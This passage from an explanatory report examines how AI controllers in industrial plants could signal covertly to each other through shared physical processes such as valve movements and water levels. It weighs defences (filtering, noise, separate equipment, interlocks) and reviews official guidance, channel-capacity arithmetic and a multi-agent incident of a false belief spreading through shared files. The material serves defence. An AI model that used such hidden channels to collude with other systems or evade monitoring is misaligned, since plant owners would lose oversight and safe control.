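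**Filtering** removes quick variations from the commands, which leaves the controller fewer ways to encode a message. The closest measurement comes from the valve-wear simulations described earlier, in which a light filter greatly reduced valve travel and made control only a little worse, but that study did not look at hidden messages. A filter also adds delay, and a heavy one can make a loop unstable.

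**Added noise** makes observation harder. In the example above with 144 bits a day, doubling the variance of the receiver's noise lowers the limit to 84. Adding the noise to the process itself makes the water level less steady, but adding it only to the copy of the data that other parties receive leaves control unaffected. In either case, the owner should record the noise and subtract it before looking for signals, because by the square-root law's formula, noise that affects watcher and receiver equally does not reduce the size of a well-hidden message.

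Gligor cites an analysis of noise in computer systems, in which dummy programs that interfered with a channel removed up to about 75% of its capacity but also slowed the system. Randomising the clock that programs could see slowed one machine by 5 to 6%.

Letting **fewer observers** see detailed readings may be the measure with the fewest drawbacks. A maintenance program that needs only hourly averages can receive 24 numbers a day instead of 86,400, one per second, without affecting control. Engineers who want the detail to diagnose a fault would lose it. The watcher should keep the full record.

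**Separate equipment** removes the shared quantity that a receiver would observe. If two cooling systems have their own pipes and pumps, their controllers can't signal through the water, but the systems also can't share a spare pump or cooling capacity on a hot day. Gligor describes the same problem in computers, where fixed shares of memory can leave one program short while another's share sits idle. A buffer tank between two stages is a partial alternative, since doubling its floor area halves how much a given change in flow changes its level.

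Most of these measures do not act on the signalling convention itself. An owner could try to prevent one from forming by using unrelated AI models for controllers that are supposed to be separate, and by not training them on a shared reward like the one in the experiments by Dineen and colleagues. However, a shared reward may also be how two controllers learn to save energy together. Nobody has tested whether removing it would prevent signalling through a plant.

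Something other than the AI has to enforce the limits the owner chooses. A small program between the AI and the valve could round each command and reject any that came too soon after the last one.

### Why network isolation is not enough

A firewall or a data diode controls only what passes along a cable, so it can't stop two devices from signalling through a physical process they both touch, as Herzberg and Kfir demonstrated. For example, a diode may let data flow only from a plant's safety zone to its business zone, but information can still return if a device in the business zone heats water and a sensor in the safety zone measures the water's temperature.

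Software has a similar weakness when agents share an environment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an accident in a public experiment in which several AI agents worked together. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it. The false belief spread through the shared file system without any agent sending a message.

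To check isolation properly, an owner would have to apply Kemmerer's method to the physical quantities that connect the zones. The owner could then estimate the capacity of each possible channel and decide whether to eliminate, limit or monitor it. Electricity supply, room temperature and shared cooling water are easy to miss because they may not appear on a network diagram.

### What official guidance asks for

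The most relevant guidance is a joint document of 3 December 2025 by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and seven other bodies. It covers AI in operational technology and asks owners to:

- limit active control by AI without a human in the loop;
- set safe operating bounds, and be able to return to conventional automation or manual control;
- log the AI's inputs, outputs and decisions under an identity of its own;
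- send data out of the plant through one-way transfers, and avoid giving outside systems a lasting connection into it;
- ask suppliers whether their AI can run on site without constant internet access.

The guidance also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. It doesn't mention covert channels, covert signalling or collusion between AI systems.

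Several of its recommendations would help anyway. A watcher can test the logs, provided the AI can't alter them. A fallback to conventional control lets the owner collect records from when the AI wasn't in charge. Sending out summaries instead of live data reduces what outsiders can observe. But the recommendations on networks could make physical signalling more relevant, because they block easier ways to communicate. An owner who follows them has more reason to check what the separated systems can sense.

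Six agencies from five countries issued broader guidance on AI agents in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns in passing that a compromised agent might cause failures by "operating through hidden channels". It advises organisations to test regularly whether agents can get past communication barriers and to keep agents from writing to logs. This advice suits plants, but the document mainly concerns language models in ordinary computer systems and does not discuss physical signals. It tells organisations to use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

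Reid and colleagues come closer to the subject in a report that Australia's industry department commissioned. They define "steganographic collusion" as "covert signalling through channels that evade detection", and they list indirect links through a shared environment as a risk. The report is not government policy, and its framework is for agents based on language models. They say the framework might also apply to narrower reinforcement-learning systems, such as the one that runs the valves at ENEOS, but do not claim that it does.

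More specific US guidance may follow. NIST is adapting its catalogue of controls to AI in a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which it renamed in October 2026 after an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government use. It plans separate sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents. So far, NIST has released a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, and the project overview does not specify whether the controls will include SC-31.

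### Does a small channel matter?

There is a good case against heavy measures to limit signalling through a valve when the AI controller runs in the cloud or has ordinary network access, because it can send more over that connection in a second than through the valve in a year. Gligor excluded some covert channels for much the same reason. Restricting the valve while leaving the connection unmonitored would make the plant run worse and do almost nothing to prevent covert signalling.

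A slow channel is also a poor way to steal a large amount of data. A hundred sensors that each produce one 16-bit reading a second generate about 138 million bits a day. A sender transmitting at 0.1 bits per second could pass on about 0.006% of that.

Damping the commands could also cause harm, such as overflowing tanks or overheated servers. These are known dangers, whereas no AI controller is known to have signalled through a plant. The five centimetres of extra water in the slow-valve example might be harmless in one tank but cause a spill in another. The joint guidance warns that AI may struggle to meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology, and the delay from damping would make this harder.

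But some secrets are small. *Wyner wiretap-like encoding scheme for cyber-physical systems* (2020) gives as examples a controller's proprietary gains and thresholds, which are only a few numbers. At 0.1 bits per second, ten 16-bit numbers would take less than half an hour to send. An owner who knows the size of a secret and how long it stays valuable can calculate a limit on the channel's rate, as Gligor did for the encryption keys. To keep those ten numbers secret for a year, the channel would have to carry less than one bit every two days. No measure described here would come close to that in a working plant without badly restricting the controller, so it would be better to keep the numbers away from the controller.

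Coordination needs even less data, since one bit may be enough to tell another controller when to act. At Gligor's strict limit of 0.002 bits per second, sending one bit takes about eight minutes. Reducing a channel's capacity can therefore protect large amounts of data, and sometimes a short-lived key, but it does very little to stop a one-bit signal to act.

For that risk, limiting what the receiving controller can do makes more sense. An interlock that neither AI can change will stop a pump from running dry whether the command came from a fault, an intruder or a hidden signal. Unlike damping, it doesn't affect control while the plant is within its safe range. It would not stop two controllers from coordinating harm within that range, such as wasting energy or wearing out equipment, but the owner would have more time to notice.
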